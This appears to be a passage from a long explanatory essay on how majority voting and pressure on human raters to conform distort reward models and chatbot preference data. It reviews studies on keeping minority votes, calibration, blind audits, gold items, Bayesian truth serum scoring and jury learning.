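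This remedy would make honest votes more important. A chatbot that matched its reward model exactly would give the gentler answer 30% of the time if raters had been honest, but only 12% if they had conformed.

### Does training on every vote make a difference?

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models from the same base model, using either majority labels or every individual vote. The votes came from HelpSteer2 and from MultiPref, in which four raters compared each pair of answers. On MultiPref pairs where no rater had rejected the majority's choice, the majority-label model gave the answer it scored higher an average 79% probability of being preferred, while the every-vote model gave 67%. These probabilities correspond to differences in reward score of about 1.3 and 0.7. On HelpSteer2 the gap was smaller, 75% against 72%.

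Discarding minority votes made the reward models more decisive, as expected from the arithmetic. But training on every vote reduced confidence even on pairs where raters agreed, and it did not help the models recognise contested pairs. The researchers measured this recognition with AUROC, which here is the chance that the gap between a model's scores for the two responses is smaller on a random contested pair than on a random uncontested one. Guessing would score 0.5. On MultiPref, the majority-label model scored 0.458 and the every-vote model 0.438. On HelpSteer2, they scored 0.482 and 0.489.

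Reward models that predicted both the average score and how much raters' opinions varied did somewhat better, scoring 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2. They predicted which answer raters preferred no less accurately. Keeping the minority's votes seems to help more when the model can represent disagreement.

Hate speech classifiers show a similar split between confidence and accuracy. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* compares three versions of BERT, a language model often used for classification, trained on the HateXplain dataset. The first learned each post's majority label. The second learned the vote shares, so a two-to-one vote became 67% and 33%. The third had a separate output for each of 106 raters, and the researchers averaged these outputs to get a prediction.

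| Measure | Majority labels | Vote shares | Separate raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on posts where raters agreed | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy on posts where raters disagreed | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Average confidence in wrong answers at the hateful/offensive boundary | 71.0% | 64.8% | 49.5% |

The paper's conclusion that changes in training cannot repair the problem, and that projects need to change how they collect labels, is stronger than its results support. Accuracy here means matching each post's single final label, so a classifier that gave the minority's answer would count as wrong. The test could still show whether a model became less certain, and both alternatives became less certain.

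Training on vote shares instead of majority labels can change a model's answers when majority voting pushes borderline cases in one direction. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) studies enthymemes, arguments that leave something unstated. Raters disagreed most about the implicit ones, and majority voting tended to label them as not enthymemes. A model trained on majority labels found 60.8% of the implicit cases, while one trained on vote shares found 70.6%. The researchers say this result does not isolate the effect of keeping disagreement, because the two models had different training objectives and a model can also find more cases by flagging more text in general.

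### Five ways to combine the same ratings

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found larger differences when they trained chatbots directly (*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*). They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot answers to gender-related prompts. Each answer had about three raters on average, and their ratings differed in about 85% of cases.

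The researchers prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways and fine-tuned seven language models on each version. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. An AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, then scored the fine-tuned models' toxicity from 0 to 1.

| Ratings used for training | Average fall in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
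| Average rating for each answer | 0.229 |
| Majority rating | 0.158 |
| First rater's rating only | 0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

The amount of data may explain some of this. The full set had 5,475 toxicity ratings of 1,761 answers, while the version limited to unanimous ratings kept only about 15% of the answers. Having less data could explain that version's poor result even if disagreement has no special value.

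Comparing majority voting with averaging is fairer, because both leave one label per answer, and averaging still reduced toxicity more. An average also reflects the minority's ratings. If two people rate an answer 2 and a third rates it 5, the majority rating is 2 but the average is 3.

The result suggests that minority ratings contained useful information about toxicity. It does not show that the chatbots represented minority views better, since a chatbot can become less toxic while its answers still don't reflect what a minority wants. The benefit appeared after Ali and colleagues had screened for careless work, removing about a quarter of recruits for failing attention checks, finishing too quickly or giving uniform answers.

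Filtering out noisy labels is compatible with preserving disagreement. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, 2025) describes a statistical method that uses information about raters' backgrounds to remove noisy labels while keeping systematic disagreements. In tests on synthetic data, it recovered the correct labels better than traditional ways of combining answers, and models trained on its output also performed better.

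### What can one score represent?

A lead of 0.85 for the list could mean that nearly everybody finds it slightly better but chooses somewhat inconsistently, or that 70% of people strongly prefer it and 30% strongly object. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that the Bradley-Terry model can represent disagreement only by shrinking the lead, so it treats both situations alike.

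An alternative gives each answer an average score, r, and a spread, s:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. When the spread is large, the vote can be divided even if the average scores differ greatly. But doubling all the scores and spreads leaves every probability unchanged, so votes alone cannot determine how large either should be.

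Fang and colleagues add labels showing whether each answer clears a low and a high threshold for quality, and prove that two thresholds are enough to determine both quantities. Their method consistently outperformed the alternatives on four datasets with divided preferences. The extra labels came from other reward models or from judges' scores, so the estimated spreads depend partly on how good those sources are.

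A much simpler correction may be enough if a project has kept the original votes. Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, studied 9,553 Instagram comments that raters had identified as cyberbullying. All five raters chose the same level of severity for only 4.1% of them. The researchers calibrated a model trained on majority labels, adjusting its probabilities after training. Across three datasets, this captured most of the available improvement in predicting how raters' answers would divide. Training on the full spread of answers added only a little more.

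Calibration can undo much of the effect of majority voting, but not the effect of pressure. In the driving example, calibrating to honest votes would bring a lead of 1.29 back to 0.85. If the raters had given in to pressure, calibrating to their recorded votes would reduce the lead only from 3.18 to 1.99.

Lowering β has the same effect on the chatbot as dividing every reward score by a constant. Engineers who find their chatbot too uniform can therefore lower β if all the leads are inflated. If only the leads on matters of taste are inflated, lowering β to correct them also weakens the chatbot's preference for correct answers.

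Even a well-calibrated model may serve some people better than others. Bisharat and colleagues used a dataset of ironic and non-ironic texts that recorded raters' gender. They found that predicting the spread of answers matched both men's and women's judgments better than predicting the majority label. The predictions still matched one group better than the other, because a shared model makes one prediction per text and cannot weight men's and women's answers differently.

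Models that predict each rater's answers separately can also be less accurate for raters who disagree more with others. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 such prediction algorithms on 46 datasets. Each standard deviation of extra disagreement went with a rise of 0.025 in squared error, measured as a fraction of the squared length of the rating scale. On a 100-point scale, that would raise a typical error of 20 points to about 25. The share of texts a rater had labelled made no clear difference to accuracy.

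This is evidence that keeping minority votes does not guarantee that a model will learn from them as well as from majority votes. But careless raters also disagree with others and are hard to predict, and many raters contradict themselves. We therefore cannot tell from the study how much of the extra error fell on people with stable minority views. Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that dataset creators who want accurate predictions should write guidelines that increase agreement. If pressure produced the agreement instead, predictions could improve just because dissenters had stopped reporting what they thought.

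### Would a benchmark notice the loss?

Reward models trained on heavily filtered votes, such as those in HelpSteer3-Preference, have scored well on benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues also found that a reward model trained on majority labels predicted individual raters' choices at least as accurately as one trained on every vote. The majority-label model was right 66.3% of the time on MultiPref, compared with 64.8% for the every-vote model, and 68.3% of the time on HelpSteer2, compared with 67.8%. These results would be surprising if losing minority votes made reward models generally worse.

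But accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher. In the driving example, a reward model that scores the list 0.85 higher and one that scores it 3.18 higher both choose the list, so both match 70% of honest raters. In practice, Bisharat and colleagues found that similarly accurate models differed greatly in how well they matched the spread of raters' answers.

The Bradley-Terry training penalty distinguishes the two reward models correctly only if the test votes are also honest. Averaged over honest votes, the penalty is 0.61 for the model with a lead of 0.85 and 1.00 for the distorted model, which has a lead of 3.18. If the test votes came from raters under the same pressure, 88% of whom choose the list, the distorted model would look better, with an average penalty of 0.42 compared with 0.46 for the other model.

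Reward models that score well can also be too certain. One leading model that Zhang and colleagues tested, from Skywork, gave its favoured answer an average probability of 84% on MultiPref pairs where raters agreed, and still gave 76% on pairs that most raters had called a tie.

Benchmarks that use an AI judge can reproduce the problem. Zhang and colleagues tested the judging instructions from Arena Hard, a benchmark on which a chatbot trained with HelpSteer3-Preference improved substantially. On MultiPref, the judge picked a winner about as often when raters were divided (73.8% of pairs) as when they agreed (73.1%). On HelpSteer2, it picked a winner somewhat less often when raters were divided (57.3%) than when they agreed (64.6%).

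The researchers then examined the 50 prompts in another benchmark, WildBench, that their model predicted would be most divisive. For 21 of them, the disagreement was about whether the chatbot should comply or refuse, and the judge always preferred compliance. Eight prompts were ambiguous. In six of those, one chatbot asked the user to clarify, and it lost in five. A chatbot designed for users who prefer caution or clarification would lose points on such prompts.

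Xu and colleagues propose two measures that would address this more directly. Pluralism fidelity is how closely a model's outputs match the spread of human answers. Minority regret is how much worse off a minority group is than it would be with a model designed for it. Suppose people who prefer the gentler answer gain 1 when they receive it and 0 otherwise. With β at 1, their regret would be 0.70 after training on every honest vote and 0.96 after training on majority votes under pressure, although ordinary accuracy would be the same in both cases.

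### Recruitment, aggregation or pressure?

A dataset in which 88% of labels favour the list can arise in at least three ways:

- **Recruitment.** The project hired raters of whom 88% prefer lists, and trained on every vote.
- **Aggregation.** About 78% of the raters prefer lists, and the project took majority votes of three.
- **Pressure.** Only 70% prefer lists, but 60% of the others gave in.

The reward model learns the same lead in each case, so comparing models trained on different datasets will not show which of these processes produced a difference.

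Ali and colleagues separately tested the effects of whom they recruited as raters and how they combined the ratings. For the first test, they trained chatbots on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. Toxicity scores were 0.035 lower after training on women's ratings than on men's. Emotional awareness scores were 0.049 higher with liberals' ratings than with conservatives', and 0.046 higher with White participants' than with Black participants'. The toxicity difference between training on all ratings and training on majority ratings was larger, at 0.084, but the amount of data may explain part of it.

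In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied aggregation without training a model. Twenty Malaysian participants judged whether answers to 107 locally relevant prompts were acceptable, with three answers and three raters per prompt. For 79% of prompts, at least two answers each had majority support, so choosing a single winner would discard an answer that most raters accepted.

That figure is less striking than it looks because participants accepted 65% of all answers. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. The result shows that raters often found several answers acceptable, but not that their choices reflected different cultural perspectives. The participants' written reasons provide some evidence of that. A reward model can also preserve the runner-up by giving two acceptable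 answers similar scores.

None of the studies described here put raters under pressure to change their answers and then trained a reward model on the results. A direct test would randomly assign raters either to a group where dissenters must explain their votes or to a group where no one has to. Both groups would judge the same pairs. The researchers would combine each group's votes in the same way, train a reward model on each set, and compare the two models using honest votes from other raters.

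The aggregation experiments are still relevant because a reward model has no information about why a vote is missing. If pressure removed the same votes as majority voting, it should have the same effect on the model. The main uncertainty is how many votes pressure removes, and which ones.

Conformity pressure may remove considered dissent more often than mistakes, because careless raters often don't realise they are in the minority. Suppose that of every 100 votes, 20 are considered votes for B and another 10 are votes for B by mistake. If 60% of the considered dissenters give in and the careless raters do not, eight considered votes and ten mistakes remain. Mistakes then make up more than half of the dissent, up from a third, and a reviewer who examines the remaining dissent will find more reason to distrust it.

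## How can a project check quality without pressing dissenters to conform?

The reviewer who messaged the third rater had a reasonable aim, because lone answers are often wrong. A project can look for mistakes without making an unpopular answer harder to give, but every method misses some bad work, and most cost money.

### Checking agreed answers too

A project can shuffle agreed and disputed items into one queue and have the reviewer label each item before seeing any rater's answer. The reviewer then can't defer to the majority or look for faults in the unpopular answer.

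In the earlier example of 1,000 factual items, the majority was wrong on 96 of the 480 split items and 8 of the 520 unanimous ones. Suppose the project can get 200 reviews from someone who is always right.

| Split items reviewed | Unanimous items reviewed | Errors corrected, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 200 (42%) | 0 | 40 |
| 150 (31%) | 50 (10%) | 31 |
| 96 (20%) | 104 (20%) | 21 |

Moving 50 reviews to unanimous items leaves about nine more errors in the data, but the project learns whether it can trust agreement among its raters. If the raters were honest and independent, a sample of 50 unanimous items would contain three or more errors only about 3% of the time. If 90% of dissenters had given in, the chance would be nearly 90%. In that case, a project that checked only splits would find very few and might conclude that its raters had improved.

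The project has to weight the results, because it reviewed a larger share of the splits than of the unanimous items. Suppose the reviewer finds 30 errors in the 150 splits and one in the 50 unanimous items. Scaling each count up to its group's full size gives estimates of 96 and about 10 errors, close to the true total of 104. Multiplying the 31 errors in 200 reviews by five would give 155. The unanimous sample is also small, so finding no errors in those 50 items would still be compatible with an error rate of nearly 6%.

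Reviewing 20% of each group misses more errors than the other options, but it removes the gap in audit rates that, in the earlier model, gives raters a reason to switch. The middle option roughly halves that gap.

None of the studies cited here tested such audits on preference raters, so the case for them rests on this arithmetic and the medical research described earlier. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a 2019 systematic review, reports that researchers typically advise against rechecking only conflicting results. Examples of blinded rechecking are easier to find. In the respiratory test study, *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, an independent laboratory retested specimens with conflicting results without knowing what those results were. But a laboratory that receives only such specimens can work out that the earlier tests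 disagreed. Including some specimens on which the tests agreed would prevent this.

Feedback can undo the benefit of a blind audit. If the reviewer gives feedback only to dissenters, they will still learn that disagreeing draws scrutiny, so the project should also tell raters about errors they shared with the majority. On a question of taste, a blind reviewer's label can't show that a rater was wrong, because it is only another opinion.

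### Reasons from everyone, and test items with real answers

Asking every rater for a reason before any consensus exists puts the same burden on dissenters as on the majority, and a similar request raised accuracy in Kutlu and colleagues' experiment. A project that can't do this for every item could mark a random tenth of items as needing a reason, as long as raters see the mark before they choose.

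Projects should read the majority's reasons as well as the dissenters'. Munir and colleagues describe methods that use written reasons to separate genuine consensus from agreement that took little effort. These methods work less well now that a chatbot can write a plausible reason in seconds.

Gold items, which have preset answers, catch careless raters with little effort if those answers are right. If a rater must get at least eight of ten items with two possible answers right, someone who is right 95% of the time will pass about 99% of such tests, while someone who guesses will pass about 5%. But if three of the ten are matters of taste and a careful rater honestly disagrees with all three preset answers, that rater can score at most seven and will always fail.

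Gold items should have answers that someone can check against evidence, such as a sum, a quotation or whether code runs. If otherwise reliable raters keep missing the same item, the preset answer may be wrong. The main weakness of gold items is that raters may recognise them and save their attention for them.

### Does the rater agree with themselves?

A project can repeat some items and check whether each rater answers them the same way each time. This requires no preset answer or majority, so a consistent dissenter can pass. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend 15–20 repeats per rater, at 5–8% of items, so each rater has to judge roughly 190 to 400 items before their score is informative. The method therefore suits regular staff better than crowd workers who do only a few dozen items. The repeats also take 5–8% of the labelling budget.

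Raters can pass a repeated-item check without being careful. Someone who always clicks the left-hand answer will pass unless the project swaps the two answers the second time, and someone who always picks the longer answer will pass even then. Careful raters may also fail when the two answers are nearly tied, so a switch from "slightly better" to "slightly worse" should count for less than a reversal between strong preferences.

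Scoring raters on agreement with others has a different risk, because it can remove dissenters along with careless raters. In *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024) removed the raters who scored lowest on CrowdTruth, a system that gives higher scores to raters who agree with others. In a dataset of 2,338 YouTube comments, removing 25 raters took away labels from 1,405 comments. In a second dataset, the filter removed 12 Republicans, three Democrats and two Independents. Chance-corrected agreement among Republicans then rose from 0.185, the lowest of the three groups, to 0.307, the highest. Some of those 12 Republicans may well have been careless, but a score based on agreement can't distinguish careless raters from those with unusual views.

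### Paying for answers that are surprisingly common

Payment can reward minority answers too. In 2004, Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum, a scoring rule for questions whose answers nobody can verify. Each respondent answers the question and predicts what share of people will choose each option. The rule rewards answers that are more common than people predicted.

In the version that Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, set out, the score for someone who chose answer k is:

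score = ln(x_k / y_k) + Σ x_j ln(p_j / x_j)

Here x_k is the share of people who chose k, and y_k is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. (A geometric mean multiplies n values together and takes the nth root.) The second part adds up a term for every possible answer j, where p_j is the respondent's own prediction of the share who chose j. This sum is zero if the predictions are perfect and negative otherwise.

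Suppose 100 raters answer the question about the father's driving, and people on each side expect their own view to be more common than the other side does.

| | 30 raters who choose the gentler answer | 70 raters who choose the list |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted share for the gentler answer | 35% | 15% |
| Score for own answer | +0.44 | −0.11 |
| Score for prediction | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Total | +0.43 | −0.19 |

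The gentler answer's actual share of 30% is higher than the predictions' geometric mean of about 19%, so the minority who chose it earns more than the majority.

This scoring shouldn't lead everyone to claim the minority view, because raters don't see the totals before answering. A rater who prefers the list expects only 15% to choose the gentler answer. If that rater also guesses correctly what each side will predict, they should expect to score about +0.04 for choosing the list and −0.13 for choosing the gentler answer. A rater who prefers the gentler answer expects +0.55 for choosing it and −0.17 for choosing the list, so both raters expect to score higher by answering honestly.

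Some evidence suggests that Bayesian truth serum works when people have a reason to lie. In *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* (2017), Frank, Cebrian and colleagues asked people to flip a coin five times in private and paid them a cent for each head they reported. Tails made up 43% of reports in the ordinary group and 47% in the truth serum group, while honest reports would have averaged 50%. In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, Weaver and Prelec asked people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised from a list in which a third of the items were made up. The scoring heavily penalised claims to recognise the fake items, and paying people by their scores made their answers more truthful.

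It is less clear that the scoring rule caused the improvement in the coin experiment. Frank and colleagues told participants that an algorithm would detect truth-telling, but did not explain how it calculated scores. Participants could also win a 50-cent bonus, ten times the most they could earn by reporting heads. In a similar experiment with dice, showing people their scores as they answered did not make them significantly more honest than just telling them about the algorithm.

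Schoenegger and Verheyen's *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum* failed to replicate an earlier positive result. On seven opinion questions about topics such as torture and free choice, it found no significant difference between the answers of people paid with the truth serum and those of people paid only for finishing. The researchers don't rule out a small effect. Nobody earned more for giving a particular opinion, so most people may have been honest already. Raters who expect to have to defend an unpopular answer have a stronger reason to misreport than these participants did, but the study gives little support for adding the truth serum to every opinion survey.

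The rule also fits poorly with how projects collect preferences. Its guarantee holds for large groups, but most items have one to five raters. In a group of three, one vote for the gentler answer gives it a 33% share. If the geometric mean of the predictions was 20%, that vote scores +0.51 even if the rater clicked at random. According to Mytsyk and colleagues, researchers have developed versions for small groups, though the first ones worked only for questions with two possible answers.

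Raters must also start from similar beliefs about how people in general will answer, which is doubtful for a pool from 77 countries. The trap that Della Penna and Reid described can arise here too. The method is a form of peer prediction, a family of methods that score people against one another. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a paper on using AI in economic theory, notes that under peer prediction, uninformative answers can earn at least as high a reward as honest ones.

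Such rules are also hard to explain. Lehmann (2024), a review of these methods, suggests that simple, intuitive ones may be easier to test and use. If a project hides its formula, as Frank and colleagues did, raters have to trust a pay system they can't check. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) adds that rewards for effort may disadvantage people with little time or experience. Hourly pay that doesn't depend on agreement avoids most of these problems, though it gives raters no extra reason to try hard.

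The scoring may suit AI models better than human raters, because training makes a model respond to the score directly, whereas a rater has to understand the incentive or trust it. Mytsyk and colleagues used the scoring to train a language model to resist users who push a wrong answer, treating several responses from the same model as the group. Under pressure, the share of answers the model changed fell from 23% to 4%, and its accuracy rose from 80% to 93%.

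### Asking raters what others would choose

A project can ask raters to predict other people's answers without using the predictions to set pay. In vicarious annotation, raters give their own answer and then predict how members of a particular group would answer. The third rater could record "I prefer B, but most people would pick A." The reviewer would then know that the rater saw the list's appeal and still preferred the gentler answer. Raters who want to show that they know what the client expects can also do so in the prediction, without changing their own answer.

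A project can test raters' attention by asking them to predict how other raters will answer, then scoring those predictions without scoring the raters' own preferences. The predictions can be checked even when the question is a matter of taste. If 70% of raters choose A, a rater who predicted 75% was close, whichever answer that rater preferred.

Predicting a group's judgments is a poor substitute for asking its members. Pandita and colleagues had Democrats, Republicans and Independents judge whether YouTube comments were offensive and predict the judgments of the other groups. They compared each predicted majority with the real one on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Democrats scored 0.25 and Independents 0.35 when predicting Republicans. Republicans scored 0.33 and Independents 0.35 when predicting Democrats.

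Republicans' majority judgments matched those of all other raters at 0.39. This comparison is imperfect because it pools the other groups, but it suggests that people who tried to predict Republicans' views did little better than if they had given their own. Pandita and colleagues propose recruiting more Independents, who can partly stand in for the other groups. They warn against this where comments contain coded insults that most people miss. Scores of 0.35 are another reason for caution.

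A second question takes time and could influence the answer to the first. Schoenegger and Verheyen found weak evidence that making predictions changes people's own answers. It is safer to save the rater's own answer before asking for the prediction.

### Keeping every label

A project that stores each rater's answer can later change how it combines them. Xu and colleagues note that HelpSteer2 originally gave only average scores but now includes the individual ratings, and they want other datasets to include them too. They also recommend recording raters' backgrounds, so that researchers can give more weight to groups with too few raters.

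To recover answers that raters changed under pressure, a project has to save each rater's first answer as well as the final one, and note any message sent in between. It could then measure how often dissenters switch after a query, a figure missing from the studies described so far.

Jury learning is a way to use individual labels when a system has to make one decision. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) trained a model to predict how each rater in a dataset would score the toxicity of a new comment. The person running the system fills 12 jury seats by specifying jurors' characteristics, such as gender, race or politics. The software picks matching raters, predicts their scores and averages them. It repeats this with 100 different juries and takes the median result.

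On a scale from 0 to 4, the model's predictions for individual raters were off by 0.61 on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model trained on combined labels. For Black raters, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. A version given only raters' groups, not their individual identities, had an error of 0.81. Much of the improvement therefore came from modeling individuals.

The researchers then asked online moderators to design juries and analysed 16 of those juries. They reversed the standard model's decision on about 14% of comments. Raters disagreed more about these comments (46% of pairs of ratings differed) than about the others (37%). The result shows that the choice of raters affects decisions, but not that the new decisions were better. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that someone could fill a jury with racists and get a racist classifier.

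Munir and colleagues later included modelling each rater among the emerging ways to preserve disagreement. But Lowmanstone and colleagues found larger errors for unusual raters, so a simulated juror may be least accurate for the people whose views a project most wants to preserve. If the original labels came from raters under pressure to conform, the simulated jurors will also agree too often.

### Cost, privacy and bad actors

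Xu and colleagues accept that preserving disagreement takes more money and computing power, but a project doesn't need to apply every remedy to every item. If 5% of a rater's work is gold items and 6% is repeats, 89% is left for new labels. The project can ask for predictions or written reasons on a random sample of items.

Privacy risks are harder to fix with money. Rater-level labels are most useful alongside details such as religion or sexual orientation, but someone could combine those details with other records to identify a rater. Members of small groups are the easiest to identify, and they may be the people a project most needs to hear from. Gordon and colleagues suggest warning raters of this risk and using techniques that make individuals harder to find in the data.

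Rules that protect dissenters could also protect people who do bad work. Gold items and repeats should catch many careless raters, but not someone who deliberately and consistently favours, say, answers that promote a particular product. Several such people working together would look like a group with a genuine minority view. Limiting how many items each person can rate would reduce the damage, as would investigating raters whose preferences follow a brand name. A project must still be able to dismiss raters, but it should need evidence beyond their disagreement with the majority.

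Some safety rules need a single answer. A chatbot can't both give and withhold instructions for making a dangerous chemical, and a company can't leave that choice to whichever rater happens to judge the item. Xu and colleagues suggest using courts as a model, since they issue one binding ruling and publish the dissenting opinions. A project could train on the ruling and keep the dissents for the next time it reviews the rule. Gordon and colleagues write that using a jury doesn't relieve a company of responsibility for the decision.

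### Which checks fit which questions?

| Question | Suitable checks | What to do with a dissenting answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Fact:** Is this medication dose correct? | Gold items, blind audits, evidence from every rater | Check it against the evidence and correct whichever side is wrong |
| **Rule:** Does this reply break the company's policy on fireworks? | Gold items for clear cases, blind audits by people who know the policy | Train on the official ruling, but keep the original answer and look for signs that the rule is unclear |
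| **Value:** Which reply would you rather receive? | Repeated items, obvious attention checks, predictions of others' answers | Keep it as a vote unless there is separate evidence of careless or dishonest work |

Many comparisons mix accuracy with preference. Suppose the list about the father's driving also gives the wrong age for renewing a licence. Raters who can only choose between A and B must weigh that mistake against the tone, and the reviewer can't tell which one decided the vote. If the project asks separately whether each reply is accurate and which one the rater would rather receive, the reviewer can correct a rater who missed the licence error without questioning their vote for B.
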